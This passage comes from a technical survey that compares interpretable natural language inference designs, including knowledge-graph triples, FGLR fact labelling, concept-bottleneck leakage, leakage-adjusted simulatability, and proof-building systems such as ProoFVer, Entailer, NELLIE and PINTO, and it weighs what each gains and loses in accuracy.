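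However, the last stage, which carries out those steps, is a neural network with 0.8 billion parameters rather than a fixed rule, and its output doesn't show which triples it used. Boufouss and colleagues say that the two ConceptNet triples about girls and parks justify the answer. But when they retrained the classifier without any ConceptNet triples, it scored 89.5 percent on SNLI, compared with 89.2 percent with them. The model probably learned in pretraining that girls are children, so it may well have reached its answer in this example without those two triples.

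The graph system therefore guarantees that users can see everything that could have influenced the answer, whereas FGLR guarantees that they can see which fact decided it. Users can also correct a triple in the graph and run the classifier again to see whether the answer changes.

### The measured price

Boufouss and colleagues trained the same Qwen3.5-0.8B on the original texts, which directly measures how much accuracy the graph model loses in exchange for interpretability. The last column of the table shows what share of the text model's accuracy above chance (33.3 percent) the graph model keeps.

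| Test set | Full text (%) | Graph (%) | Price (points) | Above-chance accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 91.6 | 89.7 | 1.9 | 97% |
| ANLI R1 | 70.4 | 56.5 | 13.9 | 63% |
| ANLI R2 | 57.2 | 46.2 | 11.0 | 54% |
| ANLI R3 | 55.3 | 46.3 | 9.0 | 59% |

On ANLI, the graph model's accuracy is 11.2 points lower than the text model's on average, weighted by the number of test items. The gap in points narrows from round to round, mostly because the text model's accuracy is closer to chance on the harder rounds. In all three rounds, the graph model loses roughly two fifths of the text model's above-chance accuracy.

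On rounds 2 and 3, the graph model scores at most a few points higher than the RoBERTa that Nie and colleagues trained on hypotheses alone, so the graph model may be making little use of the premise. Training its classifier on the hypothesis triples alone would show whether this is the case.

The graph model's SNLI score is an average of three runs, which ranged from 89.2 to 90.4 percent, and two of them stopped before the end of training. The text model's score comes from one run. Boufouss and colleagues therefore treat the accuracy loss on SNLI as at most about two points. All the ANLI scores come from single runs, but variation between runs is very unlikely to explain a gap of 9 points or more. The graph scores in the table come from a version whose ANLI training also included SNLI examples. A version trained without them scored 57.6, 48.0 and 44.9 percent, which would lower the average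 accuracy loss only slightly, to 10.8 points.

Min and colleagues found a similar loss of accuracy with another kind of graph, Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), which records who did what to whom in a sentence. They fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI and averaged ten runs. The model scored 84 percent from the sentences and 74 percent from their AMR graphs alone. The 10-point loss is striking because MNLI isn't adversarial and has much shorter premises than ANLI. In the same study, GPT-4o scored 91 percent from sentences and 68 percent from graphs without fine-tuning. Min and colleagues found that two sentences with the same meaning often get graphs that overlap very little, which leads the model to miss entailments. The rules of Boufouss and colleagues are meant to prevent this problem.

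### Would more data or the original text help?

Graphs are an unfamiliar input for a language model, so the graph classifier might need more training than the text model. To test this, Boufouss and colleagues put about 600,000 extra pairs from MNLI and FEVER through the same pipeline and trained the graph classifier on those first. The scores on the three ANLI rounds were 56.8, 47.9 and 46.1 percent, an average gain of 0.6 points.

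They conclude that the representation, not the amount of data, limits accuracy. The result does make it unlikely that a shortage of general training data explains an 11-point gap. It is weaker evidence about adversarial data, since neither MNLI nor FEVER is adversarial in the way that ANLI is. "Representation" here also includes both the limits of the 28 relations and the mistakes that the language models make in filling them in. The test can't separate the two, because the extra pairs went through the same models and presumably contain the same kinds of mistakes.

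Boufouss and colleagues also gave the classifier both the text and the graphs. It scored 92.1 percent on SNLI, compared with 91.6 percent for text alone, and they describe the two inputs as complementary. But the gain is only about 49 pairs out of nearly 10,000 and comes from one run of each model, while three runs of the graph model differed by up to 1.2 points. Min and colleagues found no gain on MNLI when they added AMR graphs to the text and averaged ten runs, though they cite *AMR4NLI* (2023), in which graph-based measures worked well alongside BERT. In any case, a model that also reads the text no longer has to base its answer on the triples, which was the reason for using them.

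### What 28 relations can't express

Most of the errors that separate the graph model from the text model involve details that the triples lose. Boufouss and colleagues identify several kinds:

- Dates and times: one relation, HasContext, covers every kind of temporal information. A later clean-up step also removes small words such as "since", so "since 1953" and "in 1953" become the same. If a trolleybus system has run since 1953, it was running in 1970. If it ran in 1953, nothing follows about 1970.
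- Comparisons and quantities: no relation expresses "taller than", "most of" or "at least three". A number survives only if the text states it explicitly.
- Belief and possibility: a triple can't contain another triple, so there is no good way to write "X believes that Y" or "X may Y". The ANLI hypothesis that Shostakovich may have been lying would probably lose its "may".

The *Ottawa Sun* passage reveals another loss, which Boufouss and colleagues don't list. It mentions two purchases. Applying their rules by hand gives roughly these triples:

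| First purchase | Second purchase |
|---|---|
| toronto_sun CapableOf acquire | postmedia CapableOf acquire |
| ottawa_sun ReceivesAction acquire | sun_media_paper ReceivesAction acquire |
| acquire HasContext 1988 | acquire HasContext april_2015 |

The system's graph has no columns. All six triples share the word "acquire", and none of them records which buyer goes with which date, so the false claim that Postmedia bought the papers in 1988 would fit the graph as well as the truth does. The order of the triples may still help the classifier, but a person reading them would have to guess or go back to the passage. This rarely matters in SNLI, where captions usually describe one event, but ANLI premises often describe several.

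### How many errors come from extraction?

Some of the lost accuracy must come from mistakes in building the graph, but nobody has measured how much. The model that splits the text gets stuck repeating itself on 7 percent of ANLI sentences. A clean-up step removes the repetitions but may also delete real facts. The model also has to replace every pronoun with a name. If it picks the wrong name, the classifier can't detect the error because it isn't given the original sentence.

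The splitting stage may lower accuracy. Boufouss and colleagues say that it makes triples easier to extract, and cite their own earlier work. Pommeret, Gerald and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Atomic Propositions Help Weak Extractors*, tested a smaller version of the splitting model on a task where the extractor names the relation between two known entities. In most languages, propositions helped the weakest language model they tested. But the stronger Qwen3-4B's accuracy on English sentences fell from 71.4 percent to 59.6 percent when it worked from propositions instead of the original text, mainly because the propositions left out about 13 percent of the entities.

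The graph system uses an even stronger extractor, Qwen3.5-9B, so it might do better without the splitting stage. But its splitting model is also larger and may lose fewer entities.

Training the same 0.8-billion-parameter classifier on the atomic propositions as ordinary sentences, without turning them into triples, would help show which step lowers accuracy. If the classifier scored close to the text model's 60.6 percent average on ANLI, most of the loss would come from using triples, whereas a score close to the graph model's 49.5 percent would mean that most of it came from splitting the text into propositions.

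### Accuracy and ease of checking

The three designs use different base models, so the fairest comparison is between each one and the same base model reading the full text.

| Design | Accuracy lost on ANLI | What a reader can check | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-text facts (FGLR, DeBERTa-large) | 0.4 points, with a hypothesis-conditioned fact | Whether the premise supports the deciding fact | Why the model gave the fact its label |
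| Copied spans (JEDI, DeBERTa-large) | 2.5 points, or 8.4 if the spans alone decide | Whether the span bears on the hypothesis | Why the overall classifier chose its label, and how the rest of the text affected the span's |
| Triples (Qwen3.5-0.8B) | About 11 points | Whether each triple follows from the text | Which triples mattered |

Copied spans are the easiest facts to verify because a reader can see that the words are in the premise. They can be harder to understand, though, since a span may contain a pronoun without the name it refers to. A span can also mislead if it starts or stops in the wrong place. If a passage says that some people consider a book a fabrication, a span that leaves out "some people consider" presents an opinion as a fact.

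People may check rewritten text faster than original passages. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) compared two kinds of help for people judging whether claims were true. With an explanation from ChatGPT, they were right 74 percent of the time and took about one minute per claim. With ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, they were right 73 percent of the time and took two and a half minutes. The rest of the paper's title is "Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong", and convincing invented facts are also the main danger of FGLR's design. But ten paragraphs take much longer to read than one highlighted span, so JEDI's spans might be just as quick to check as a generated fact. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) used human ratings to compare quoting with rewriting in seven systems that answer questions. It recommends different balances between answer quality and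 ease of verification, depending on the use.

Triples take the most work to check. The girls-in-a-park example has only twelve, but propositions produce an average of 3.6 triples each, and the system can add up to 80 more from ConceptNet. An ANLI premise with ten propositions could therefore give a reader more than 100 triples to check, with no indication of where to start. Boufouss and colleagues haven't yet measured whether people can do this. They propose a study in which people try to correct wrong predictions by editing the triples.

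## How much of a decision do the facts explain?

FGLR's facts fully explain the last step of a decision, because fixed rules turn the facts' labels into an answer. The facts explain the earlier steps much less well. When people checked the labels for 100 ANLI examples, only about a quarter of the facts that FGLR labelled "entailment" really entailed the hypothesis.

### What the rules guarantee

The rules use only the facts' labels, so a user who knows the labels can work out the answer without the model. In the *Ottawa Sun* example, the two facts about the 1988 purchase fully explain the answer.

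This guarantee holds even when a label is wrong or a fact is false, because it covers only the step from labels to answer.

The user can't see why the model gave a fact its label. *Logical Reasoning with Span-Level Predictions for Interpretable and Robust NLI Models* acknowledges that each span decision is no more interpretable than the output of a standard neural network. Span labels can still expose an unsupported assumption. In one case, SLR-NLI labelled the span "a man" as entailed when the premise mentioned a tattooed basketball player but not the player's gender. A black-box model could also assume the player was a man without anyone noticing. But the span label doesn't show which words led to the assumption.

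The choice of facts is just as opaque. GPT-3 gives no reason for including one detail and leaving out another, and a reader needs the original passage to notice an omission. The rules also don't check whether a fact matches the passage. If GPT-3 had written the wrong year for the purchase, FGLR would have applied the same rules to it.

### How often are the fact labels right?

Stacey and colleagues compared the labels from FGLR and FactAI with human labels for each fact in 100 validation examples. Neither system received the hypothesis-conditioned fact.

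| Label | Precision, FGLR | Precision, FactAI | Recall, FGLR | Recall, FactAI | F1, FGLR | F1, FactAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Neutral | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Contradiction | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.64 |

Precision is the share of a model's "entailment" labels, for example, that are correct. Recall is the share of the facts that truly entail the hypothesis that the model finds. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high:

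F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For FGLR's entailment labels, this gives 2 × 0.24 × 0.76 / 1.00 = 0.36. FGLR finds most of the facts that entail the hypothesis, but it also labels many other facts as entailing it.

The high scores for neutral facts mean little, because the table implies that almost nine in ten facts were neutral. A model that labelled every fact neutral would usually be right but would explain nothing. The scores for the other labels matter more, but they are based on few facts, probably two or three dozen for each label. Some of FGLR's false entailments also had no effect on the decision, because a contradiction elsewhere on the list overrode them.

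The average F1 over the three labels is 0.70 for FactAI and 0.66 for FGLR. But without conditioned facts, FGLR is 3.5 points more accurate than FactAI on the ANLI test set. Training on facts seems to have made the answers more accurate and the explanations slightly less accurate, with better contradiction labels but worse entailment labels. This evidence comes from only two training runs, which Stacey and colleagues chose because the systems were equally accurate on these 100 examples.

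### Right answers from wrong labels

FGLR sometimes has to mislabel a fact to reach the correct answer. In the example about Marina Prior's album, the release date and the chart position are in separate facts. Without the conditioned fact, FGLR can answer "entailment" only by giving that label to a fact that doesn't entail the hypothesis on its own.

Such cases are probably common, because the lists often lack a fact that implies the whole hypothesis. If a user noticed the error and changed the label to "neutral", a correct answer would become wrong.

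SLR-NLI's labels look better, although its test is easier. The test uses e-SNLI, a version of SNLI in which people highlighted the words that justify each label. It checks whether each span containing all the highlighted words has the same label as the whole pair. SLR-NLI's labels matched for 84.75 percent of these spans, or 88.29 percent after training on the human highlights. The test skips all other spans, so it misses wrong labels on irrelevant phrases.

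Hiding the longer spans in some training examples raised span accuracy by about 3 points but left accuracy on whole pairs unchanged at 90.33 percent. Two models can therefore be equally accurate on whole pairs and still differ in how often their explanations are right.

### When the wording gives away the answer

An explanation can also reveal the label through its wording. In one example from Kumar and Talukdar (2020), in *NILE*, a dog jumps to catch a toy, and the hypothesis is that an animal is jumping to catch an object. Their system generates an explanation for each possible label:

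- Entailment: "A dog is an animal."
- Contradiction: "A dog cannot be jumping to catch a toy and object simultaneously."
- Neutral: "The object may not be a toy."

The words "is", "cannot" and "may not" are enough to guess which label each sentence supports. If one model writes a single explanation and a second model uses it to predict the label, the first model has in effect already chosen the label, and the second only has to recognise the sentence pattern. This is leakage, because the predicted label depends on something other than the information the explanation gives a reader.

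NILE instead gives a classifier all three explanations along with the original text. To test whether the classifier used the explanations' content, Kumar and Talukdar replaced each one with a random explanation of the same type from another pair. Accuracy on SNLI fell only from 91.6 to 88.1 percent, so the classifier relied little on that content.

They then trained the classifier to score mismatched explanations lower than the right ones. After this change, the same swap reduced accuracy from 91.3 to 35.3 percent, about the level of chance. The new training lowered accuracy on the SNLI test set by only 0.2 points.

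A more common test of faithfulness would have rated the flawed classifier higher. It measures how well the model does with only the explanations, without the original text. The flawed classifier scored 69.4 percent and the corrected one 46.1, even though the flawed one made little use of the explanations' meaning.

Versions of NILE without the original text as input lose more accuracy. They scored between 84.1 and 88.1 percent on the SNLI test set, compared with 91.5 percent for a similar classifier that gets the text.

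GPT-3 wrote FGLR's listed facts without seeing the hypothesis, so they can't reveal the label in this way, but the conditioned fact can. The hypothesis itself may also leak the label, since DeBERTa reads all of it with every fact. A model that Nie and colleagues trained on hypotheses alone scored between 43 and 50 percent on the ANLI rounds, so a "contradiction" label might depend more on a word in the hypothesis than on the fact. NILE's swap would help test this. If FGLR received facts from an unrelated passage, nearly all the labels should become neutral. Stacey and colleagues don't report such a test.

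### Leakage through scores

Numerical scores can also leak information. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to give each image of a handwritten digit two scores, one for whether it was a 4 and one for whether it was a 5. A second network used only these scores to predict whether the digit was odd or even. The images included no 4s or 5s, so the true answer was always no for both, and the second network should have been right half the time, but it was right 69 percent of the time.

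The scores helped predict whether a digit was odd or even because they also reflected how much it looked like a 4 or a 5. A 9, for example, probably looks more like a 4 than a 0 does. The first network learned its concepts before the odd-or-even task was introduced, so leakage can occur even when the two stages are trained separately.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information that scores carry about the label beyond the yes-or-no concepts:

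leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here y is the label, c is the set of yes-or-no concepts, ĉ is the set of scores, and H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. In the digit example, c is always "no, no", so H(y | c) is 1 bit. An accuracy of 69 percent implies that the scores leak at least 0.11 bits.

Replacing scores with yes-or-no values reduces the problem. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that on artificial datasets whose concepts were unrelated to the label, accuracy was high with scores but close to 50 percent with yes-or-no values. FGLR's threshold of 0.5 gives the same protection, since a contradiction score of 0.45 affects the answer no more than a score of 0.05. But the protection is incomplete. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts can reveal a surprising amount about an image.

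A learned final step can also hide bad concepts. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) uses artificial images whose shape, colour and texture determine which of 36 classes they belong to. One model learned these concepts from images that looked very different from the test images, and another learned them from an object detector's labels. A trained classifier reached 100 percent accuracy with either model's concepts. Replacing the classifier with the correct rule for turning concepts into classes reduced accuracy to 21 percent for the first model and 4 percent for the second. Guessing would give about 3 percent.

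FGLR's rules are fixed, so they can't adapt to bad labels as that classifier did. But FGLR learns to label facts by training on the pair's label, without human fact labels to keep the meanings stable. "Entailment" can therefore drift towards meaning "probably true", which would fit the entailment label's precision of 0.24.

### Can an observer predict the model's answer?

If an explanation conveys how a model works, it should help someone predict what the model will do. Researchers call this simulatability. An explanation that states the answer would also pass this test, so *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposes a score that controls for this leakage.

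An observer first predicts the model's answer from the input alone, then from the input and the explanation. The gain is the change in the observer's accuracy. An explanation counts as leaking if the observer can predict the answer from it without the input. The leakage-adjusted score (LAS) gives leaking and non-leaking explanations equal weight:

LAS = ½ × (gain for leaking explanations + gain for non-leaking explanations)

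Suppose that 900 of 1,000 explanations leak and raise the observer's accuracy by 9 points, while the other 100 lower it by 10 points. The ordinary average is a gain of 7.1 points, but LAS is −0.5.

Hase and colleagues used a language model, T5-Base, as the observer. The table shows their SNLI results.

| Explanation | Observer's accuracy (%) | LAS |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 98.4 | 4.3 |
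| One for each possible label, before a classifier chooses | 99.8 | 6.7 |
| Written to support the label already predicted | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Written before the prediction, then given to a classifier | 93.9 | 0.6 |
| Written without seeing the label, and not used to predict it | 93.7 | −15.8 |

The fourth design is the most similar to FGLR, although its classifier also reads the original text. Its explanations barely helped the observer. Explanations written after the prediction did better, even though they couldn't have influenced it, so a high LAS doesn't show that an explanation is faithful.

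LAS is also imprecise on this dataset. About 97 percent of the human explanations leaked the label, so half of their score depends on the remaining 3 percent. The two highest model scores have margins of error above 4 points.

Three of the researchers then acted as the observer for 600 examples, giving 1,800 responses. In 78 percent of cases, they agreed with T5 about whether an explanation leaked. Human and automatic LAS values for individual examples were only moderately correlated, at 0.29. People were better at predicting human answers, and T5 was better at predicting model answers, by an average of about 13 points. An explanation may therefore be more useful to an automatic observer than to a person.

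Asking people to rate explanations didn't solve the problem. LAS poorly predicted the 902 ratings from crowd workers, and the best predictor was whether the explanation gave away the answer.

Hase and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy from any of the four designs. The largest drops were 0.5 points on SNLI and 2.1 points on a set of common-sense questions. The common-sense result is weak evidence against a trade-off, because a test of about 1,000 questions is too small to reliably detect a loss of a point or two.

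Annotators also checked NILE's explanations for correctness. On the first 100 SNLI test items, the corrected version chose the right label 91 times, and all five annotators accepted the explanation for 69 items. On 100 items from MNLI, which was not in its training data, it chose the right label 64 times, and all three annotators accepted the explanation for 33 items. The number of accepted explanations therefore fell more than the number of correct labels. But the annotators judged whether an explanation was correct, not whether it helped them predict or correct the model.

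A prediction test for FGLR would have to hide the fact labels, since anyone who saw them could apply the rules and be right every time. One group could see the premise, hypothesis and facts, and another only the premise and hypothesis. The difference in how often the two groups correctly predicted FGLR's answer would show how much the facts help.

### Measuring interpretability

A trade-off between accuracy and interpretability can be measured only if both have a scale. Barbiero and colleagues call a model interpretable to a user if the model and the user reach the same results from the same inputs. FGLR's rules easily meet this definition, because a user has only four combinations of "any contradiction?" and "any entailment?" to check. Its labelling step can't be checked completely, because there is no limit to the facts it might receive. Stacey and colleagues compared a small sample of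 that step's labels with human labels, so the F1 scores from that comparison can also serve as rough interpretability scores.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) lists three common measures for concept models: the accuracy of the answers, the accuracy of the concepts, and intervenability, which is whether answers improve when an expert corrects the concepts. For FGLR with one list of facts, correcting every label could raise accuracy from 58.4 percent to at most about 85 percent, given the gaps in the lists.

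*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong et al., 2026) counts how many concepts contribute to a decision. It treats a model as basically a black box if hundreds of small contributions outweigh the few that a user can read. FGLR does well on this measure when it answers "contradiction" or "entailment", because one or two facts are usually enough. A "neutral" answer takes more work to check, since the user has to confirm that every fact on the list is irrelevant.

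Leakage is also a problem for measures of written reasoning. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) scores reasoning by how useful its opening part is to another model, then recalculates the scores without the cases that reveal the answer. Its leak detectors had F1 scores of 0.82 on mathematics problems, 0.75 on science questions and 0.70 on law-school admission questions, so some leaks probably remained.

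### Does a partial explanation count?

Researchers disagree about whether a model is still interpretable if it uses information outside its explanation. Mahinpei and colleagues argue that this leakage can make an explanation misleading, because a concept's influence on the answer may come from other information contained in its score. De Santis and colleagues add that concept models are often much less accurate than black-box models once researchers control for leakage.

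Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is harmless and often necessary, because the list of concepts is rarely complete. In one test on bird photographs, adding 500 unnamed features to a model with only 22 named concepts raised its accuracy from 47.6 to 73.3 percent, while the named concepts stayed about as accurate. With suitable training, the model still responded to corrections. On average, the five features it weighted most heavily for each species included 4.3 of the five that a model without leakage relied on most. Espinosa Zarlenga sees little reason to prefer the less accurate model, since its explanations are incomplete too.

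This is a good argument when users mainly want to correct a model, but a weaker one when they want to know why it gave a particular answer. The extra 26 points of accuracy come from 500 unnamed features, and large weights on the named concepts don't show how much those features contributed together.

The same disagreement would arise if FGLR's classifier could read the premise as well as the facts. This could be an improvement by Espinosa Zarlenga's measures, as long as correcting a fact still changed the answer appropriately. But FGLR would no longer meet Stacey and colleagues' definition of atomic inference, because a user could not be sure that the listed facts had decided the answer.

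## What happens when an answer needs several facts chained together?

FGLR gives the wrong answer when a hypothesis follows from two facts together but from neither alone. Several systems avoid this by building a chain of readable statements. Where these systems have been compared with direct-answer models of similar size, they have been about as accurate. Current language models also chain facts by reasoning in writing before they answer. This usually raises accuracy, but the answer may not depend on the written reasoning.

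### Two correct labels and a wrong answer

Suppose a premise contains two facts, that a suit of armor is made of metal and that metals conduct electricity. The hypothesis is that a suit of armor conducts electricity, which clearly follows. But FGLR compares each fact with the hypothesis separately. The fact about armor doesn't mention electricity, and the fact about electricity doesn't mention armor, so the correct label for each is "neutral". With no score above 0.5, FGLR's rules give "neutral" for the whole pair. In symbols,

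f_1 and f_2 together ⇒ h, but f_1 alone ⇏ h and f_2 alone ⇏ h

A better labeller can't fix this, because both labels are already right. FGLR could also score every pair of facts, but seven facts form 21 pairs, which would raise the number of judgements from 7 to 28. If each judgement has a 3 percent chance of being a false contradiction, the chance of at least one rises from 19 to 57 percent. Groups of three would add another 35 judgements, so a practical system has to choose which facts to combine.

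In FGLR, the hypothesis-conditioned fact combines several facts into one, but readers can't see how the language model that wrote it combined them. Stacey and colleagues found that strong performance on ANLI doesn't require reasoning across facts, but they acknowledge that other datasets may require it.

### ProoFVer: rewriting a claim step by step

*ProoFVer* (Krishna, Riedel and Vlachos, 2021) checks claims against sentences from Wikipedia. It uses natural logic, which reasons directly on ordinary words instead of translating them into formulas. A language model, BART-large, works through the claim from left to right and replaces each part with matching words from the evidence. It marks each replacement with one of six logical relations, such as "equivalent", "more specific" or "mutually exclusive".

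Fixed rules then turn the sequence of relations into a verdict. The verdict starts as "supported" and can change at each step. If the claim calls a work a short story and the evidence calls it a novel, the relation is "mutually exclusive" and the verdict becomes "refuted". If the term in the evidence is unrelated to the one in the claim, the verdict becomes "not enough information".

A proof can use several evidence sentences. In one example, an extra step links one sentence to the next by inserting the name "Spanish Empire". The software lets BART copy words only from the claim and the evidence, so it can't invent facts the way GPT-3 can.

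About 10 percent of the claims in the development set of FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, need more than one sentence of evidence. ProoFVer got 67.5 percent of these right. A version that wrote a separate proof for each sentence and took a majority vote got 60.1 percent. On claims that need one sentence, the two versions were less than a point apart. This is good evidence that judging evidence piece by piece lowers accuracy when a claim needs several pieces.

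On the FEVER test set, ProoFVer scored 79.25 percent, compared with 75.96 and 74.07 percent for two neural classifiers using evidence from the same search method. With a newer search method, it scored 79.47 percent, compared with 79.16 percent for a DeBERTa classifier, a lead of only about 62 claims out of 19,998.

None of these classifiers is an exact counterpart to ProoFVer, because none uses BART. ProoFVer also needed extra training information. FEVER's annotators had made claims by altering Wikipedia statements, for example by negating them, and Krishna and colleagues used records of those alterations to select training proofs. Without the records, accuracy on the development set fell from 80.2 to 58.3 percent. The researchers recovered nearly all of the loss by training a classifier on about two fifths of the records to predict the alterations.

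The proofs also help people predict the system's verdict. Fifteen volunteers, who didn't know the rules, predicted it correctly 82 percent of the time from the proofs and 69 percent from the evidence alone. When the verdict was "not enough information", the proofs barely helped.

Mistakes are easy to trace too. ProoFVer wrongly marked as "supported" a claim that the television series *Psych* is neither a drama nor a comedy, although it is a comedy drama according to the evidence. It had marked two negations, and the second cancelled the first. A reader can find the faulty step but can't tell why BART chose those relations. *QA-NatVer* (2023) also uses natural logic but chooses each relation by asking a model questions about the two matching pieces of text.

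### Entailer: proofs from a model's own beliefs

ProoFVer needs evidence to work from. Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022), in *Entailer*, instead have a language model supply the facts. Their system uses T5-11B, a model with 11 billion parameters, to answer multiple-choice questions:

1. It turns each possible answer into a statement, such as "A suit of armor conducts electricity."
2. It writes premises that would together entail the statement.
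3. It scores how likely each premise is to be true and how likely the conclusion is to follow.
4. It may support a premise with further premises, up to three levels deep.
5. It chooses the answer with the highest-scoring proof.

The score of a one-step proof is a product:

proof score = (product of the premise scores) × (score for the inference)

The model gave high scores to the statements that armor is metal and that metals conduct electricity, but an uncertain score to the conclusion that armor conducts electricity. Suppose the premises score 0.98 and 0.97 and the inference scores 0.95. The proof score is their product, about 0.90, even if the model's direct score for the conclusion is only 0.60. Entailer extends a branch only when doing so raises the score.

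The same trained model can answer by building a proof or by scoring each statement directly, which makes this the best-controlled comparison among the proof-building systems. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, both methods scored 75.2 percent. On QuaRTz, which tests qualitative relationships, proofs scored 75.4 percent and direct answers scored 74.1 percent.

Direct and proof-based answers tied on OpenBookQA, but they often differed on individual questions. On 51 of the 500 questions, the direct answer was right and the proof-based answer was wrong. If that count comes from the same version of Entailer as the tied scores, the proof-based answer must have been right on another 51 where the direct answer was wrong. The standard error of the difference is then about 2 points, so the test could easily have missed a loss of 2 or 3 points from using proofs.

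Tafjord and colleagues also examined those 51 failures. A third came from a false premise, a fifth from a faulty question and the rest from bad reasoning. The most common reasoning fault was a premise that nearly repeated the conclusion. Such a proof explains almost nothing, because the answer still depends on the model's direct judgement.

Six annotators checked proofs for 100 correct answers and found that the conclusion clearly followed in just over 70 percent. The same was true of only 34 percent of explanations from Macaw, a system that writes an explanation without building a proof. The main practical drawback of building proofs is the time it takes, about six minutes for a question with four options when proofs go up to three levels deep.

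### NELLIE: proofs that end in known facts

Entailer can base a proof on any statement its model rates as true. *NELLIE* (Weir, Clark and Van Durme, 2022) requires every branch to end in a statement found in a trusted collection or in the question itself. The main collection has about 9,000 science facts. If no stored fact entails a statement, a language model with 3 billion parameters generates two premises for it, and the search continues from those. A proof's score is the lowest score among its steps.

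| System | EntailmentBank questions (%) | WorldTree questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| NELLIE, 3B | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Entailer, 3B, one level | 64.9 | 47.7 |
| Entailer, 3B, up to three levels | 48.7 | 45.2 |
| Entailer, 11B, one level | 71.1 | 74.1 |
| Entailer, 11B, up to three levels | 73.2 | 73.2 |

The comparison has no 3B model that answers directly, so it doesn't measure how much the proofs reduce accuracy. It does show that deeper proofs on EntailmentBank lowered the small Entailer's accuracy by 16 points but raised the large one's by 2. A weaker model probably accepts more false premises, and each extra step gives it another chance to do so. Requiring stored facts seems to remove much of this risk, though both benchmarks suit NELLIE because they were built around the fact collection it uses.

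The requirement also means that missing facts can lead to wrong answers, a problem that FGLR's fact lists share. Among 136 wrong answers, the most common cause was that NELLIE found no proof of the correct option. Adding everyday facts, such as the one about armor being metal, raised its accuracy on OpenBookQA by 11 to 12 percent.

True facts don't guarantee a valid proof. NELLIE once produced a proof that sound can travel only through solids, based on the facts that solids are made of matter and that sound travels only through matter. Both facts are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because air is also matter. When Weir and colleagues inspected 50 proofs of correct answers, they found 39 fully acceptable.

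### Selection-Inference: hiding the question

A model given the question can pick an answer first and then write steps that lead to it. *Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022) makes this harder by splitting each step into two stages, both run by the same 7-billion-parameter model. The selection stage receives the question and all the facts, but it can only copy facts. The inference stage receives only the selected facts and writes a new one. The model adds the new fact to the list of facts, and after a fixed number of steps the last inference is the answer.

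In one example, the question is what colour Greg is. The system selects two facts, that Brian is a lion and that Brian is white, and infers that lions are often white. It then combines this with the fact that Greg is a lion and answers "white". The reader can see that the answer depends on a generalisation from one lion.

The table shows average accuracy on ten logic tasks. Each model received five worked examples and no additional training.

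| Method | 7B model (%) | 280B model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Selection-Inference | 58.8 | – |
| Written reasoning, then an answer | 41.3 | 44.0 |
| Direct answer, written freely | 2.9 | 31.2 |
| Direct answer, chosen from a list | 57.3 | 51.5 |

The advantage over a direct answer is either 56 points or 1.5, depending on the baseline. The larger figure is misleading because free answers count only if they match the expected wording exactly, and the 7B model may often have failed on wording. The smaller figure probably understates the benefit, since choosing from a list is easier than writing an answer. Neither comparison shows any sign that the restriction lowers accuracy on these tasks, but the tasks are artificial and the context always contains everything needed for the answer. *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (2022) develops the method further and keeps the rule that selection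 can't invent facts.

### PINTO: training a classifier to use its reasons

The proof-building systems restrict how the answer is computed. *PINTO* (Wang, Chan and colleagues, 2022) instead uses training to encourage a classifier to rely on written reasons, or rationales. GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters, writes a rationale for each possible answer, so that it doesn't have to pick one in advance. T5-base, which is about 90 times smaller, then reads the question, the options and the rationales and chooses an answer.

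During training, the researchers sometimes hide the rationales or replace 30 percent of their words at random. They then train T5-base to be less confident by changing the target probabilities:

new target = (1 − ε) × original target + ε × equal probabilities

With five options and ε set to 0.5 for illustration, the target for the correct answer falls from 1 to 0.6, and the target for each other option rises from 0 to 0.1. This should train T5-base to assign high probability to an answer only when the rationales make sense.

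| Dataset | T5-base, no rationales (%) | T5-base writes a rationale, then answers (%) | PINTO (%) | GPT-NeoX alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 58.7 | 52.0 | 61.7 | 38.4 |
| StrategyQA | 58.1 | 50.2 | 60.9 | 55.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 55.9 | 48.9 | 58.9 | 33.8 |
| QASC | 35.6 | 33.3 | 37.8 | 32.6 |

PINTO beats the same T5-base model without rationales by 2.2 to 3.0 points. As with FGLR's conditioned fact, some of the gain must come from the knowledge of a larger model, here GPT-NeoX. But GPT-NeoX does worse than T5-base when it answers alone, so the gain doesn't come simply from GPT-NeoX having better answers.

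When T5-base had to write its own rationale before answering, accuracy fell by 2.2 to 7.9 points. Readable reasoning clearly made this small model less accurate, although it had learned to write rationales from GPT-NeoX, which was a weak teacher on these tasks.

PINTO's answers still depend mostly on the question. When Wang and colleagues gave it rationales written for a different question with the same options, accuracy fell by only 2.6 points on CommonsenseQA and 1.6 on OpenBookQA. On CommonsenseQA, it then scored about the same as T5-base without rationales. The rationales therefore seem to account for PINTO's gain over T5-base, but not for most of its correct answers. The equivalent swap reduced the accuracy of the corrected version of NILE to about chance.

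### Letting a program compute the answer

Another way to tie an answer to its reasoning is to have the model write the reasoning as code. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023), a language model translates a question into symbolic steps, which a conventional program then carries out. If a shop opened in 1984 and stayed open for 15 years, the model might write "closed = 1984 + 15", and the program would return 1999.

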